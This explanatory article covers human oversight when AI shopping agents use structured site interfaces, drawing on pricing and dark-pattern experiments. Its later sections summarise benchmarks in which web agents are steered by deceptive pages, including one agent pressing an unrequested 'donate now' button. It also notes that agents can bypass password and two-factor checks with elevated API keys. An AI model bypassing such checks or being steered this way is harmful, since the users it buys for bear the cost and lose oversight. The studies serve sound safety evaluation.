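# Human oversight when websites serve software agents instead of people

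## How agents reach a website, and what a person sees

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user on websites and other services. It uses a large language model to interpret the user's request, pick an action, read the result and pick the next action. If a user asks for a pair of shoes, the agent can search a shop, fill the cart and, if the user allows it, place the order.

People designed websites for other people. A shop's page is a visual interface, with pictures, prices, buttons to click and boxes to tick. Someone buying shoes there passes through several pages before paying, and on each one they could notice a delivery charge, an extra they did not ask for or the wrong size, and stop. Each of these chances to notice a problem and stop is a checkpoint. Checkpoints are a large part of a buyer's oversight, which is the ability to notice what is happening in a purchase, understand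 it, and stop or undo it.

Some sites now also offer a structured interface, a set of named operations that software calls directly. Each operation's inputs and outputs have set types, such as a date or a number. An agent that uses this interface can skip the site's pages, so the person may see fewer pages or none. How many they see depends on how the agent reaches the site. If a user types "Buy me white shoes in size 10 for under $80", the request can reach a shop in three ways.

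### Operating the visual page

The agent can open the shop's ordinary page in a browser and use it as a customer would, without the shop having to do anything. According to *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), the model may receive a screenshot at each step, the page's code arranged as a tree of elements (the Document Object Model, or DOM), or the accessibility tree (a pared-down version of the page that browsers produce for screen readers). Many agents combine these.

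To buy the shoes, the agent types "white shoes" into the search box, receives the results page, ticks size 10, opens a product, clicks the button to add it to the cart and goes to checkout. An automation library such as Playwright performs each click and returns the changed page. The web agents in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) had 21 such operations, including clicking, typing, choosing from a menu, filling in a form and taking a snapshot of the page.

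If the browser is open on the user's screen, the user sees all those pages go by at the agent's pace, with the same prices and ticked boxes that any customer would get. But watching does not reveal everything, because agents can also run scripts on a page. In one task from *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent jumped to a chat message by changing the page's address from a script, and on a bank's page it pulled 81 table rows straight out of the code. A person watching that browser would have seen pages change, but not which rows the agent had read.

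The person and the agent may also have different information about the same page. Lù and colleagues point out that a screenshot leaves out the contents of a closed menu, while the DOM contains much that never appears on screen.

### Calling tools that an open page offers

A shop's developers can instead describe, inside the page, what an agent may do there. Each operation is called a tool and has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts and their types. The main proposal for doing this is WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol), which Google Chrome (2026) presents as a proposed web standard.

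The unofficial guide *WebMCP* describes four steps. The page registers its tools with the browser, and the agent gets the list from the browser. The agent then requests a call with inputs that match the tool's schema, and the browser runs the page's own code for that tool inside the user's signed-in session. A Google Chrome Labs demonstration, also called *WebMCP*, puts the request "Book me Tuesday at 2pm" through the same booking form with and without tools. The agent has to interpret about 40 elements of page code when there are no tools, but otherwise only has to choose from three tools. Its booking call then consists of a tool name, date, time, name and email address.

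Shopify, whose software runs online shops for merchants, offers tools that would cover the whole shoe purchase. According to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, one tool searches the catalogue and returns products with prices and availability. Another returns a product's sizes and colours and which combinations are in stock. A third replaces the cart's contents with the items the agent sends. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool leaves the cart as it is and returns its current contents to the agent. Other tools move to checkout, fill in the delivery details and place the order after the buyer confirms it. The ability to place orders is recent. In late August 2026, Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* described Shopify tools that took the shopper as far as checkout but did not complete the purchase.

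The user can see a fair amount on this route. Shopify runs everything in the tab the shopper is looking at, so the shopper sees the cart fill. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes further signals from the agent's side. An arrow in the address bar turns blue while ChatGPT is using a site's tools, and clicking it lists the tools and what they do. The conversation also keeps a record of the activity in order.

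A shopper's tab could go from the home page to a full cart without ever showing a product page. Shopify's search tool sends its results directly to the agent, and its product tool can take the shopper to the product page but does not have to. OpenAI also warns that site tools may do things that the visible page does not offer.

A web page can be open without anyone looking at it. Google Chrome designed WebMCP mainly for a browser on the user's own machine "with a human in the loop", but acknowledges that the tools may also run in a headless browser, which has no window. In April 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare added WebMCP to the browsers it hosts for developers on its own computers, according to *Browser Run adds WebMCP support* (2026).

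### Calling a company's server

The remaining route is through an application programming interface, or API, and loads no page. An API is a set of requests that one program can send to another over a network, and companies have long used APIs to connect their own apps and partners. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common format for such requests from AI agents. Anthropic created it in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it for apps inside ChatGPT in late 2025, according to MCPowered, an unofficial site about the protocol. WebMCP borrows MCP's idea of a tool with a name, a description and a schema, but MCP tools run on a server and work with no webpage open.

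Here the user types the request about the shoes into a chat app. The agent sends the shop's server a message requesting white shoes in size 10, and the server returns a list as structured data. Lù and colleagues explain that MCP doesn't keep track of what the customer is looking at, so the agent has to request the whole list again to get it sorted by price. Commerce protocols such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) standardise the shopping requests themselves. UCP Checker (2026), which keeps a directory of shops that support UCP, describes the catalogue search as an MCP message that the agent sends to an address the shop publishes.

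The user sees whatever the platform (the company that runs the agent and its app) puts on the screen. That might be a card with a photo and a total, a line of text, a request for approval, or nothing until the confirmation email arrives. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as normal for agents to book flights and draft documents "without the human ever visiting the underlying web resource".

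Direct access can also let agents skip security checks. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent holding an elevated API key, a credential with broad permissions, can get past password prompts and two-factor checks, such as a code sent to a phone. Their warning concerns internal APIs, which a site built for its own pages to use. Those pages handle the security steps, and the server behind them doesn't verify that the steps were completed. People who build a server for agents can choose to make the server itself require a sign-in or an approval.

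### What developers gain

A visual web page is expensive for a language model to read. Models process text in tokens, fragments of words that providers charge for by the million. Lù and colleagues note that the code of a single page can exceed a million tokens. At the $2 per million they assumed, a 20-step task that sends a page of that size to the model at each step would cost about $40. This is the top of the range, since most pages are smaller and screenshots use fewer tokens, but it shows why nobody wants agents to shop this way at scale.

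Reliability is the other attraction. In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue that when a screen is ambiguous, people fill in what is missing but agents often fail. They want every operation to have an explicit contract stating its inputs, outputs, side effects and ways of failing.

Measured savings are less consistent than the argument suggests. A developer quoted in InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* cut token use by roughly 90% by replacing screenshots with WebMCP tools when testing web applications. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three agent systems with and without tools on WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, and found that tools generally increased token use. Only the system with just a few tools per site finished in fewer steps. Much of the waste came from searching huge tool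 libraries and from poor tools that a language model had written. A shop that publishes a dozen well-made tools should do better, though the comparison did not test this.

Agents also leave available tools unused. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave agents both the screen and a set of MCP tools for desktop programs. Even a reasoning model called a tool on fewer than one task in five, and on fewer than one in four of the tasks that had a suitable tool. So even when a shop offers a structured interface, an agent may have made a given purchase through the ordinary page. ChatGPT also falls back on ordinary browsing when a page has no suitable tool.

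Lù and colleagues propose a new kind of interface, built for agents and standard across sites, because they do not think existing APIs or MCP are adequate. They deliberately leave its detailed design to others. One of their six principles is that it should preserve human agency by letting a person pause an agent partway through a task and redirect it. But a person usually needs to see the state of the order to know when to pause. Lù and colleagues suggest keeping the ordinary page in step with the agent's actions so that a person can look at it. This would help, but they leave the choice to each developer.

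### What sites offer and what people use

In April 2026 almost no large website had a structured interface for agents. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* presented a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains. Webhosting.today (2026) reported that fewer than 15 of them passed any of the checks for machine-readable descriptions of what a site can do, including the one for WebMCP support. UCP Checker's directory listed 3,643 verified shops that month.

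The numbers then rose quickly because a few companies turned tools on for all their customers at once. Shopify did so in August for every storefront built with Liquid, its template language. By October, almost 100,000 domains on the e-commerce platform Commerce.com offered WebMCP shopping tools, according to Cloudflare (2026). These counts mostly reflect decisions by platforms, and many of the merchants may never have thought about offering tools to agents. WooCommerce, which has more than 4.3 million live shops, cannot turn tools on for all of them at once. According to webhosting.today (2026), its June release gave agents a standard way to manage a shop's products and orders, but checkout for shoppers was only planned.

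Users have fewer options. OpenAI added WebMCP to the browser inside its ChatGPT desktop app on August 25. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that Chrome has it in a public trial that runs through version 156, and stresses that the specification is a community draft and not a web standard. Search Engine Journal found no support in Firefox or Safari. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is neutral on the proposal, and the team behind WebKit, Safari's engine, opposes it, partly over privacy and security.

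There is little evidence of actual use. When Search Engine Journal looked in August, neither OpenAI nor Shopify had published figures for tool calls, completed tasks or purchases. According to The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*, automated visitors make nearly 58% of webpage requests by Cloudflare's count. That share includes every crawler that indexes the web, so it doesn't show how much people use agents. The article also reports that activity by agents that click, fill in forms and transact grew nearly 8,000% in a year, but a growth rate that large usually means there was very little activity to begin with.

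Shopify said in August that orders it attributes to AI had tripled in a year, according to a Webscale newsletter for merchants (2026). The newsletter also cites data from the marketing agency Brainlabs, 54 of whose clients got about 200,000 visits a month from AI platforms, a bit over 1% of the nearly 15 million they got from ordinary search. Many of these visits and orders probably come from people who followed a link in a chat and then used the normal page. Shoppers who find a product in ChatGPT used to be able to pay inside the chat, but now finish the purchase on the merchant's own site, thekeyword.co reported in May. In late 2026, structured shopping is widely available, but nobody has shown that many people buy through it.

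### The screen as an inspection window

One view is that losing the pages matters for oversight because the screen always let customers inspect the deal as well as operate the shop, even if no designer had inspection in mind. People who came for shoes also saw the total, the ticked box for insurance and the old delivery address. InfoQ gives the example of a refund tool that works while the refund policy behind it is out of date. An agent using it "can execute the wrong action cleanly", where a person might have hesitated.

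The opposing view is that people clicked through pages and hardly inspected anything. On this view, both people and software can check a short list of items, quantities and charges more easily than six pages of marketing. Google's pitch for WebMCP leans this way. In its travel example, the user authorises the queries and approves the finished itinerary instead of watching an agent click through forms. Wang and colleagues expect screens to remain mainly for supervision, debugging and exceptions.

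The argument is older than language models. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences, and a magazine for interface designers published excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, get immediate feedback and can undo their actions. He held that people who can see and predict what a system does are willing to take responsibility for the result. According to the press release for one of the conferences, CHI 97 (1997), his side argued that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment".

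Shneiderman's best example showed how people notice things that nobody had asked about. It was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the days each had waited for a decision on treatment. His team saw odd lines in the chart and took them for a bug, but after a few clicks they found a series of drug arrests, all from one county on one day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people notice by eye. Another example came from the second debate, which a colleague of Maes photographed with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. Almost all the pictures were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman put part of the blame on himself for giving poor instructions, part on the photographer, and perhaps part on the camera's maker, whose design failed to give feedback.

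Maes answered that people have too much to keep track of and must delegate. She did not mind giving up control over how a mechanic fixes her car, as long as the job gets done reasonably well. Kasbah, one of her group's projects, was an early system similar to today's shopping agents. A user could tell an agent to sell a music CD within two months, asking $12 and accepting no less than $9, and the agent would negotiate with the other side.

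Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted automation that people could supervise, and asked the builders of agents to put more work into showing users what is happening. But Maes's reassurance depended on users still having the ordinary interface to look at, because her agents worked with an application "just like you interact with the application". That isn't true of every route today. When an agent calls a server, the user may have no such view of the order. Maes had also chosen tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a web page, and a wrong purchase can do more.

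Shneiderman's last request to his audience was for studies of real users doing real tasks. For shopping, such studies would measure how often buyers caught a problem while it was on their screen.

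## Listing what a person could notice on screen, and how often people did

Few researchers have followed shoppers through a website and counted the problems the shoppers caught. Several have run an easier kind of study, changing what a page shows or when, and measuring how many people still buy. Their results are easier to understand alongside a list of the checkpoints in an ordinary purchase.

Two older ideas about interfaces explain why a screen can work as a checkpoint. The psychologist Don Norman used the term "gulf of evaluation" for the effort a person needs to work out what state a system is in and whether it is the one they wanted. A cart page that lists the goods and totals the charges keeps this gulf narrow, because the buyer only has to compare the page with what they had in mind. The gulf is much wider if the page shows only "Order placed" and a reference number. The usability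 specialist Jakob Nielsen put "visibility of system status" first among his ten rules of thumb, which means that a system should promptly inform people about what is going on. In a purchase, people need that information before the money leaves their account. Both ideas concern what a screen lets people see, but whether people look varies a great deal from one checkpoint to the next.

### Eight checkpoints in one coffee order

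In an invented example, someone who wants to try a new coffee finds a bag online for $24. Shipping costs $6.95, and the shop has already ticked a box for a $4 extra, so the buyer pays $34.95 today. The offer is also a subscription. From the second month the coffee costs $32, so with the same shipping and extra, each renewal costs $42.95. The first twelve deliveries cost $507.40, which is $34.95 plus eleven payments of $42.95.

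The buyer has eight chances to catch something, roughly in this order:

| Checkpoint | What the buyer can notice | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | The bag costs $24 | Open the product page or move on |
| Rival options in view | Another roaster sells a similar bag for $28 with free shipping | Choose the other bag |
| Running total | The cart has gone from $24 to $34.95 | Look for the reason, remove something or leave |
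| Preselected box | There is a tick beside a $4 extra that the buyer never asked for | Untick it, which saves $48 over twelve deliveries |
| Renewal terms | The order repeats every month at a higher price | Switch to a single purchase, or set a reminder to cancel |
| Order review | One page has the items, quantity, address and total | Correct a mistake or go back |
| Pay button | The label reads "Subscribe and pay" and not just "Pay" | Press it or stop |
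| Bank authentication | The bank asks the buyer to approve $34.95 to this shop | Reject the payment |

None of these screens shows $507.40. All the numbers are on the site, but the gulf of evaluation is wide because the buyer has to find the renewal price, add the shipping and the extra, multiply by eleven and add today's payment. The shop could print a yearly figure, but only by assuming that the customer stays for a year. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), an experiment with AI buyers and complicated prices, notes that the total of a recurring fee depends on the assumed period and usage, and changes if the customer behaves differently. Here the total is $34.95 for a buyer who cancels after the first bag and $1,022.80 for one who forgets about the subscription for two years.

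The ticked box and the renewal terms are easy to miss because the order goes ahead if the buyer ignores them. The pay button and the bank's request stop the order until the buyer acts, but they give less information. The bank's request typically shows the shop's name and today's $34.95 but nothing about next month, and the renewals usually go through without another request. However, unlike the cart and checkout pages, the bank's request comes from a company that isn't selling the coffee.

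The order of the screens also matters. On the first screen, the $24 bag looks cheaper than its $28 rival. Shipping brings the $24 bag to $30.95 even without the extra, so the rival was cheaper. But the cart shows this only a few pages after the rival appeared.

### Showing a fee early or late

StubHub, a ticket resale website, tested the effect of this kind of delay on its own customers. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses the experiment. StubHub had included its fees in every price it showed since January 2014. For about ten days in August 2015, it kept doing so for a random half of its US visitors, with a conspicuous notice that there was nothing more to pay. The other half saw prices without fees until they had picked a ticket and gone to checkout. The fees were about 15% of the ticket price, plus shipping on some orders. Several million people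 visited the site during the trial.

Many people noticed a fee that first appeared at checkout and acted on it. Among visitors who reached checkout, 18.5% of those seeing the fee for the first time went on to buy, compared with 33.4% of those who had seen the full price all along. Checkout worked as a checkpoint where people could see the total, decide that the ticket wasn't worth it and leave.

Despite those departures, visitors who saw the lower prices first were 14.1% more likely to buy something over the ten days than visitors who saw full prices from the start, because they were much more likely to pick a ticket and take it to checkout. They also spent almost 21% more in total.

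Part of the extra spending came from people choosing better seats. Among those who bought, the late-fee group spent 5.4% more on average and was more likely to sit in the front few rows. A percentage fee adds more dollars to an expensive ticket than to a cheap one, so leaving it out makes the good seats look like a better deal. Blake and colleagues attribute at least 28% of the additional revenue to this upgrading. This matters for oversight because these buyers meant to buy a ticket, and may have wanted one at either price, but chose a more expensive one than they would have if they had seen the full price.

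A buyer who first sees the fee at checkout can, in principle, go back and choose a cheaper ticket. Someone who wants to spend $100 and finds that a $100 ticket costs $115 can look for one listed at $87. The group shown fees only at checkout returned to the listings more often than the others, sometimes several times. Blake and colleagues take this as a sign that showing fees late makes comparison difficult, since the listings page still shows prices without them.

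Familiarity with the site reduced the effect only a little. Showing fees late raised spending by about 21.5% among newcomers and by 15% among people with ten or more recorded earlier visits, who had ample opportunity to learn about the fee. These regular visitors were only 6% of the sample, and they may have differed from newcomers in other ways, such as income.

Buyers in the late-fee group were 3.3% less likely than the other buyers to abandon the site over the following year, which is some evidence against the idea that StubHub had fooled its customers. Blake and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because buyers also learn from a purchase whether the site is fast and reliable. Some may have stayed because they were happy with their better seats. The experiment measured how people reacted to a total shown at two different moments, so we don't know how many regretted the purchase.

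An earlier StubHub trial found an effect in the same direction. In 2012, StubHub normally added its fees at the end of a purchase, but it included them from the start for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. People were about 13% less likely to buy tickets to those 33. With so few matches, the estimate is rough, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in thirteen. Blake and colleagues also cite a grocery store experiment by Chetty and co-authors (2009), in which leaving a 7.35% sales tax off the shelf label led to 8% more revenue.

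Showing a fee late does not always increase sales. A study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and co-authors (2019), which Blake and colleagues also discuss, covered more than 34,000 online customers of a large German cinema. The cinema did not show its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy, but more dropped out when they saw the total, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers argued that fees shown late have little effect online, where a person usually has one product in mind and can back out with a click.

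StubHub's customers could also back out with a click, so easy cancellation can't be the whole explanation. The number of options seems more important. Someone who wants to see a particular film has one price to accept or refuse, but a StubHub visitor has compared dozens of seats at incomplete prices, and the checkout page corrects only one of those prices. The coffee buyer's situation is closer to the StubHub visitor's, because the $24 bag was wrongly ranked first in a comparison.

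### When full prices became compulsory

After the 2015 trial, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across its whole site. It continued to do so in the US until May 2025, when a federal rule began requiring sellers to show full prices for event tickets. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, later sued StubHub for complying late. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes three screens that a buyer saw when purchasing a ticket to an American football game. The first two advertised the ticket for $236. The third, the checkout page, added tax and a $59 fee, which alone raised the price by 25%. It listed tickets, fees and taxes on separate lines without a total, so even a buyer who read the whole page had to add them up.

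The complaint also indicates how much StubHub thought it gained by omitting the total. The FTC alleges that the company planned to switch to showing full prices in stages, leaving National Football League tickets until last because the league was about to publish its schedule and StubHub expected exceptional traffic. In an internal review in June 2025, StubHub noted that sales had at first risen while competitors were already showing full prices and it was not, and explained this as "Lowest lead-in price wins". StubHub paid $10 million to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, according to McKenna's *StubHub to Pay $10 Million for Failing to Disclose Full Price*.

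The rule change was a chance to see whether the 2015 result holds when every seller has to show the total. Most of the public evidence so far comes from companies with an interest in the answer. *Story Stocks* (2025), a column for investors, reported that StubHub put the one-off loss to the North American ticket resale market at 10%, which is in the same range as the experiments. But StubHub was explaining weak spots in its results at the time, so it had a reason to blame the rule. StubHub's *FY2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still mentions the rule's effect on year-on-year comparisons but doesn't give its size. It also mentions the end of Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, which had raised the previous year's sales.

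Live Nation, which runs concert venues in most US states, reported the opposite. It said artists sold more tickets in the first six months after it introduced full prices at its venues, which it did before the federal rule. But Live Nation was campaigning for a nationwide requirement, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the price display from that of a good concert season. StubHub's randomised trial is more reliable than either company's account, though it dates from 2015 and covers a market where some rivals were still hiding their fees.

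Better recent data comes from Airbnb, but it concerns the hosts, who set the prices. In January 2019 Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the prices it showed to users in the European Union, while users elsewhere still saw the fees only later in the booking. Tran, Madio and colleagues (2026), in *Cleanin' It Up*, followed London listings through 2018 and 2019. About 27% of the listings never charged a cleaning fee, and many of their hosts seem not to have realised that competitors did. Once the fees were visible, hosts whose places were unexpectedly cheap raised their prices by 6–7%. Hosts with many EU guests also cut their cleaning fees, but only by about 60 pence. Showing the total price therefore helps sellers see how much more they could charge, as well as helping buyers compare.

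### Steering people past the chance to refuse

A seller can also show the price clearly but make the offer harder to refuse. This is a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they did not intend or would not make if well informed. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2019, published in a law journal in 2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how well these designs work.

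The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an online survey about privacy, given to roughly 2,000 American adults. Near the end, participants read that they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan, free for six months and then billed monthly. They believed their own money was at stake until the researchers told them the truth afterwards. One group could accept or decline with a single click. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, where the page recommended accepting, and declining took another screen or two. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added a confusingly worded question and pages of text about identity theft that people could not skip until a timer ran out.

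Strahilevitz (2022) summarised the results for California's privacy agency. In the group with a simple choice, 11% accepted the plan. The mild design raised this to 26% and the aggressive one to 42%. Counting people who closed the survey without answering as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. Quitting is another way to stop a transaction, and those who quit were mainly people shown the aggressive design.

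The mild design may be the more worrying of the two. According to the University of Chicago Law School, it more than doubled acceptance and was less likely to anger people than the aggressive design. Someone who never notices the steering won't complain, cancel or warn others about it, as an angry customer might. Less educated participants were also more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated ones.

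Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the monthly charge, showing some participants $2.99 and others $8.99. Where a dark pattern was in use, tripling the price made no real difference to how many people accepted. On StubHub, by contrast, seeing a price 15% higher on the first page changed what people bought. This is probably because StubHub's visitors were comparing prices to choose something, while the survey participants were trying to finish a form that happened to include a price. A visible number is a useful check mainly for people who are using it to decide.

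The second experiment compared individual techniques. The most effective were hiding information in less visible print, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal. Messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sales. The effective techniques all interfere with the checkpoint by making the relevant fact harder to see or harder to act on.

These percentages probably overstate what would happen in a shop. Survey participants have little at stake and want to finish quickly, and these participants paid nothing. The comparison between the groups is still sound, because these conditions applied to all of them. The ticked box in the coffee order is a mild case, since a single click removes it and few buyers would be angry about $4.

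### Terms that hardly anyone opens

Shoppers rarely read long terms and conditions, unlike a prominent total. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part.

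Some lawyers and economists had argued that low readership need not matter. If a minority of careful buyers reads the terms and shops elsewhere when they are bad, sellers in a competitive market have to offer decent terms to everyone. This works only if the minority is large enough for sellers to care about, and two shoppers in a thousand are probably too few. Bakos and colleagues add that the terms on a website are easy to reach. The obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding them.

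A more prominent link should therefore not help much, and *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) tested this with browsing records from software shoppers. Making the contract easier to find did not significantly increase the number of people who read it. The few who read it were no less likely to buy when the terms favoured the seller, so the contract failed as a checkpoint even for them.

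Ignoring a licence agreement can be reasonable, because it may take half an hour to read, mostly concerns disputes that never happen, and can't be negotiated. A renewal charge is different because every subscriber pays it. If the coffee shop mentions the $32 renewal only in its linked terms, and its customers behave like the software shoppers, one or two buyers in a thousand will open them. If the words "then $32 a month plus shipping" appear next to the $24, far more people will see them while they are still choosing. It's harder to say how many would change their minds, because the StubHub trial tested a fee due the same day, and people may care less about a charge that is a month away and that they intend to avoid by cancelling.

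### Warnings that people have seen before

The remaining checkpoints in the coffee order are short and hard to avoid, but buyers see them repeatedly. People tend to respond less to something the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. The best evidence for how this affects decisions on the web comes from security warnings, the full-page messages a browser shows before opening a suspicious site.

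In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million such warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and about phishing, where a fake site tries to steal a password. Earlier laboratory studies had led many experts to believe that people ignore nearly all security warnings. Users clicked through more of the warnings about a site's security certificate, 70% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox.

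Repetition may account for part of that gap. Once a user had accepted a site's certificate, Firefox by default saved the decision and stopped showing the warning. Chrome showed it each time, so its users saw more warnings about sites they had already decided to trust. The two browsers' warnings also looked different and took a different number of clicks to dismiss, and the study could not fully separate these causes.

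Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, observed habituation more directly. Using brain scans and eye tracking, they found that people's attention to warnings declined over a working week. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions some apps requested. Participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller in a group whose warnings changed appearance each time.

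Browser research since 2013 is more encouraging than habituation alone would suggest. Felt and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that the safe choice was a prominent button and the option to proceed was harder to find. The redesign largely failed to make people understand the warning, but nearly 30% more users stayed off the site. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the same technique, but here the easy option served the user. Robert Reeder and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had just heeded or ignored a real warning. The reasons depended heavily on the situation, and habituation was not the main one.

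Shopping gives people even more practice at clicking through than browsing does, because almost every purchase comes with an order review or a request from the bank, and nearly always nothing is wrong with it. None of these studies measured how often people catch an error on either screen, so the warnings are only a rough guide. StubHub's checkout page was also routine, but many people still stopped there, probably because the total was higher than the price they had just seen. The coffee buyer who expects to pay $24 has the same reason to stop when the cart shows $34.95. When the bank asks them to approve $34.95 a minute later, they already expect that amount, and the screen doesn't show the $42.95 that will leave the account next month.

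## How agents cope with pages designed to steer people

The buyers in the StubHub trial and the dark-pattern surveys clicked through the pages themselves. Someone who asks an agent to order the coffee has already given up most of the eight checkpoints, whether the agent uses the shop's ordinary pages or a structured interface. Without a structured interface, the agent works through the ordinary pages, whether or not the user watches. So a structured interface often replaces an agent's use of those pages, and only sometimes a person's.

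Since 2025, several research groups have measured how well agents resist pages designed to steer people. Their results matter for the case against structured interfaces, because if dark patterns steer agents more easily than people, a user who delegates might be safer when the agent never opens the page.

### What an agent perceives

An agent that reads a page's code gets the text in code order, which may differ from the order on the screen. It can also lose the size, colour and spacing that show a person which label belongs to which button. An agent that works from screenshots sees the same image as a person but can miss small or faint details.

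In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added dark patterns to live websites and found errors both in agents that see only screenshots and in agents that also read page code. On the UPS site, they added a pop-up with a close button that was hard to see. People and screenshot-only agents had the most trouble with pop-ups like this. Browser Use, open-source software that gives a model both screenshots and page code, did better, probably because it drew a box around the close button. On the Starbucks site, the researchers disguised an advertisement as a checkout button, with the word "Advertisement" in small type above it. Browser Use drew its box around the button but not the label. With two of the three models tested, it avoided fewer than half of the disguised advertisements, while the screenshot-only agents avoided 84%.

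Agents can also act on a page in ways that a person can't. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, ran Browser Use without screenshots on a mock news site. A person would have to close each pop-up to reach the page behind it, but the agent clicked on the page behind them and opened several more pop-ups. It eventually pressed "donate now" on a political advertisement it had ignored when there were no pop-ups.

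An agent can miss a deception even when it has the information needed to detect it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) changed where a link led. The agents received both a screenshot, which did not show the change, and the accessibility tree, which did. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still consistently failed to detect the change.

### Agents and people on the same pages

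*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compares how agents and people respond to dark patterns on websites. It includes 600 tasks on AI-generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real sites. A task might be to buy a bouquet for under $30 from a shop that has already ticked premium shipping. Agents could always avoid the dark pattern and still finish the task. An agent that bought the right flowers but left the box ticked counted as steered. The researchers also gave tasks to 200 people, without warning them about the dark patterns.

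According to the paper's summary, dark patterns steered agents in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people, but the detailed results vary more. On the generated sites, the rate was 71–79% for four models in the same simple setup, 68% for Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and 60% for OpenAI's o3 in Browser Use. On the real sites, it was 55–71% for agents and 33% for people. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own computer-use agents were steered less often on a sample of 60 tasks, at 47% and 42%, though both also failed many tasks outright. When Cuvin and colleagues removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, the agents completed almost every task and never made the unwanted choice, so the patterns clearly caused the errors.

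Guo and colleagues found that agents fell for dark patterns about as often as people did. Their study used 313 tasks on 55 sites, with five agents and 29 people. The people fell for 32.5% of the dark patterns they met, and the agents for 32% to 38%. The human participants were mostly young, well educated and used to shopping online, so other shoppers might do worse.

People failed about a third of the time in both studies, so the disagreement is about agents. One reason may be that the agents faced different kinds of decisions. Agents in *SusBench* resisted more than 90% of fake popularity claims, but similar claims in *DECEPTICON* worked 60–94% of the time. In the *SusBench* example, the claim promoted a free trial that the user hadn't asked for, so an agent could decline it. An agent that has to choose between two products may treat a claim that one is popular as evidence in its favor.

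The studies agree more closely about preselected extras, such as the ticked box in the coffee order. Sneaking, which covers these extras and fees that appear late in a purchase, worked on people in 55% of the relevant *DECEPTICON* tasks and on agents in 50–86%. In *SusBench*, people avoided 44% of preselected options and agents avoided 13–37%, although no single agent differed from people by a statistically significant amount on any one pattern. People avoided these tricks about half the time, and an agent buying for them would probably do so less often.

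All these agents worked alone, whereas *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also examined the role of human oversight.

### Agents too clumsy to be fooled

A low rate of falling for dark patterns can be misleading, because an agent may avoid them only by failing its task. Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents on TrickyArena, a set of four mock websites with 14 dark patterns that the researchers could switch on and off. On average, the agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time, ranging from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. But Agent-E both avoided the dark pattern and failed the task in two thirds of its runs, so its low rate was not a sign of good judgement. Recordings of such failures showed that the weaker agents mostly got stuck or gave up early, which can stop an agent from ever reaching a dark pattern, such as an unwanted warranty at checkout.

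One of the best-known results from *DECEPTICON* is that bigger models are easier to steer. Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. From the smallest to the largest, the share of tasks in which the dark pattern worked rose from about 40% to 74%, but the share completed successfully also rose, from 12% to 39%. The larger models may have fallen for more tricks partly because they got far enough into the tasks to encounter them.

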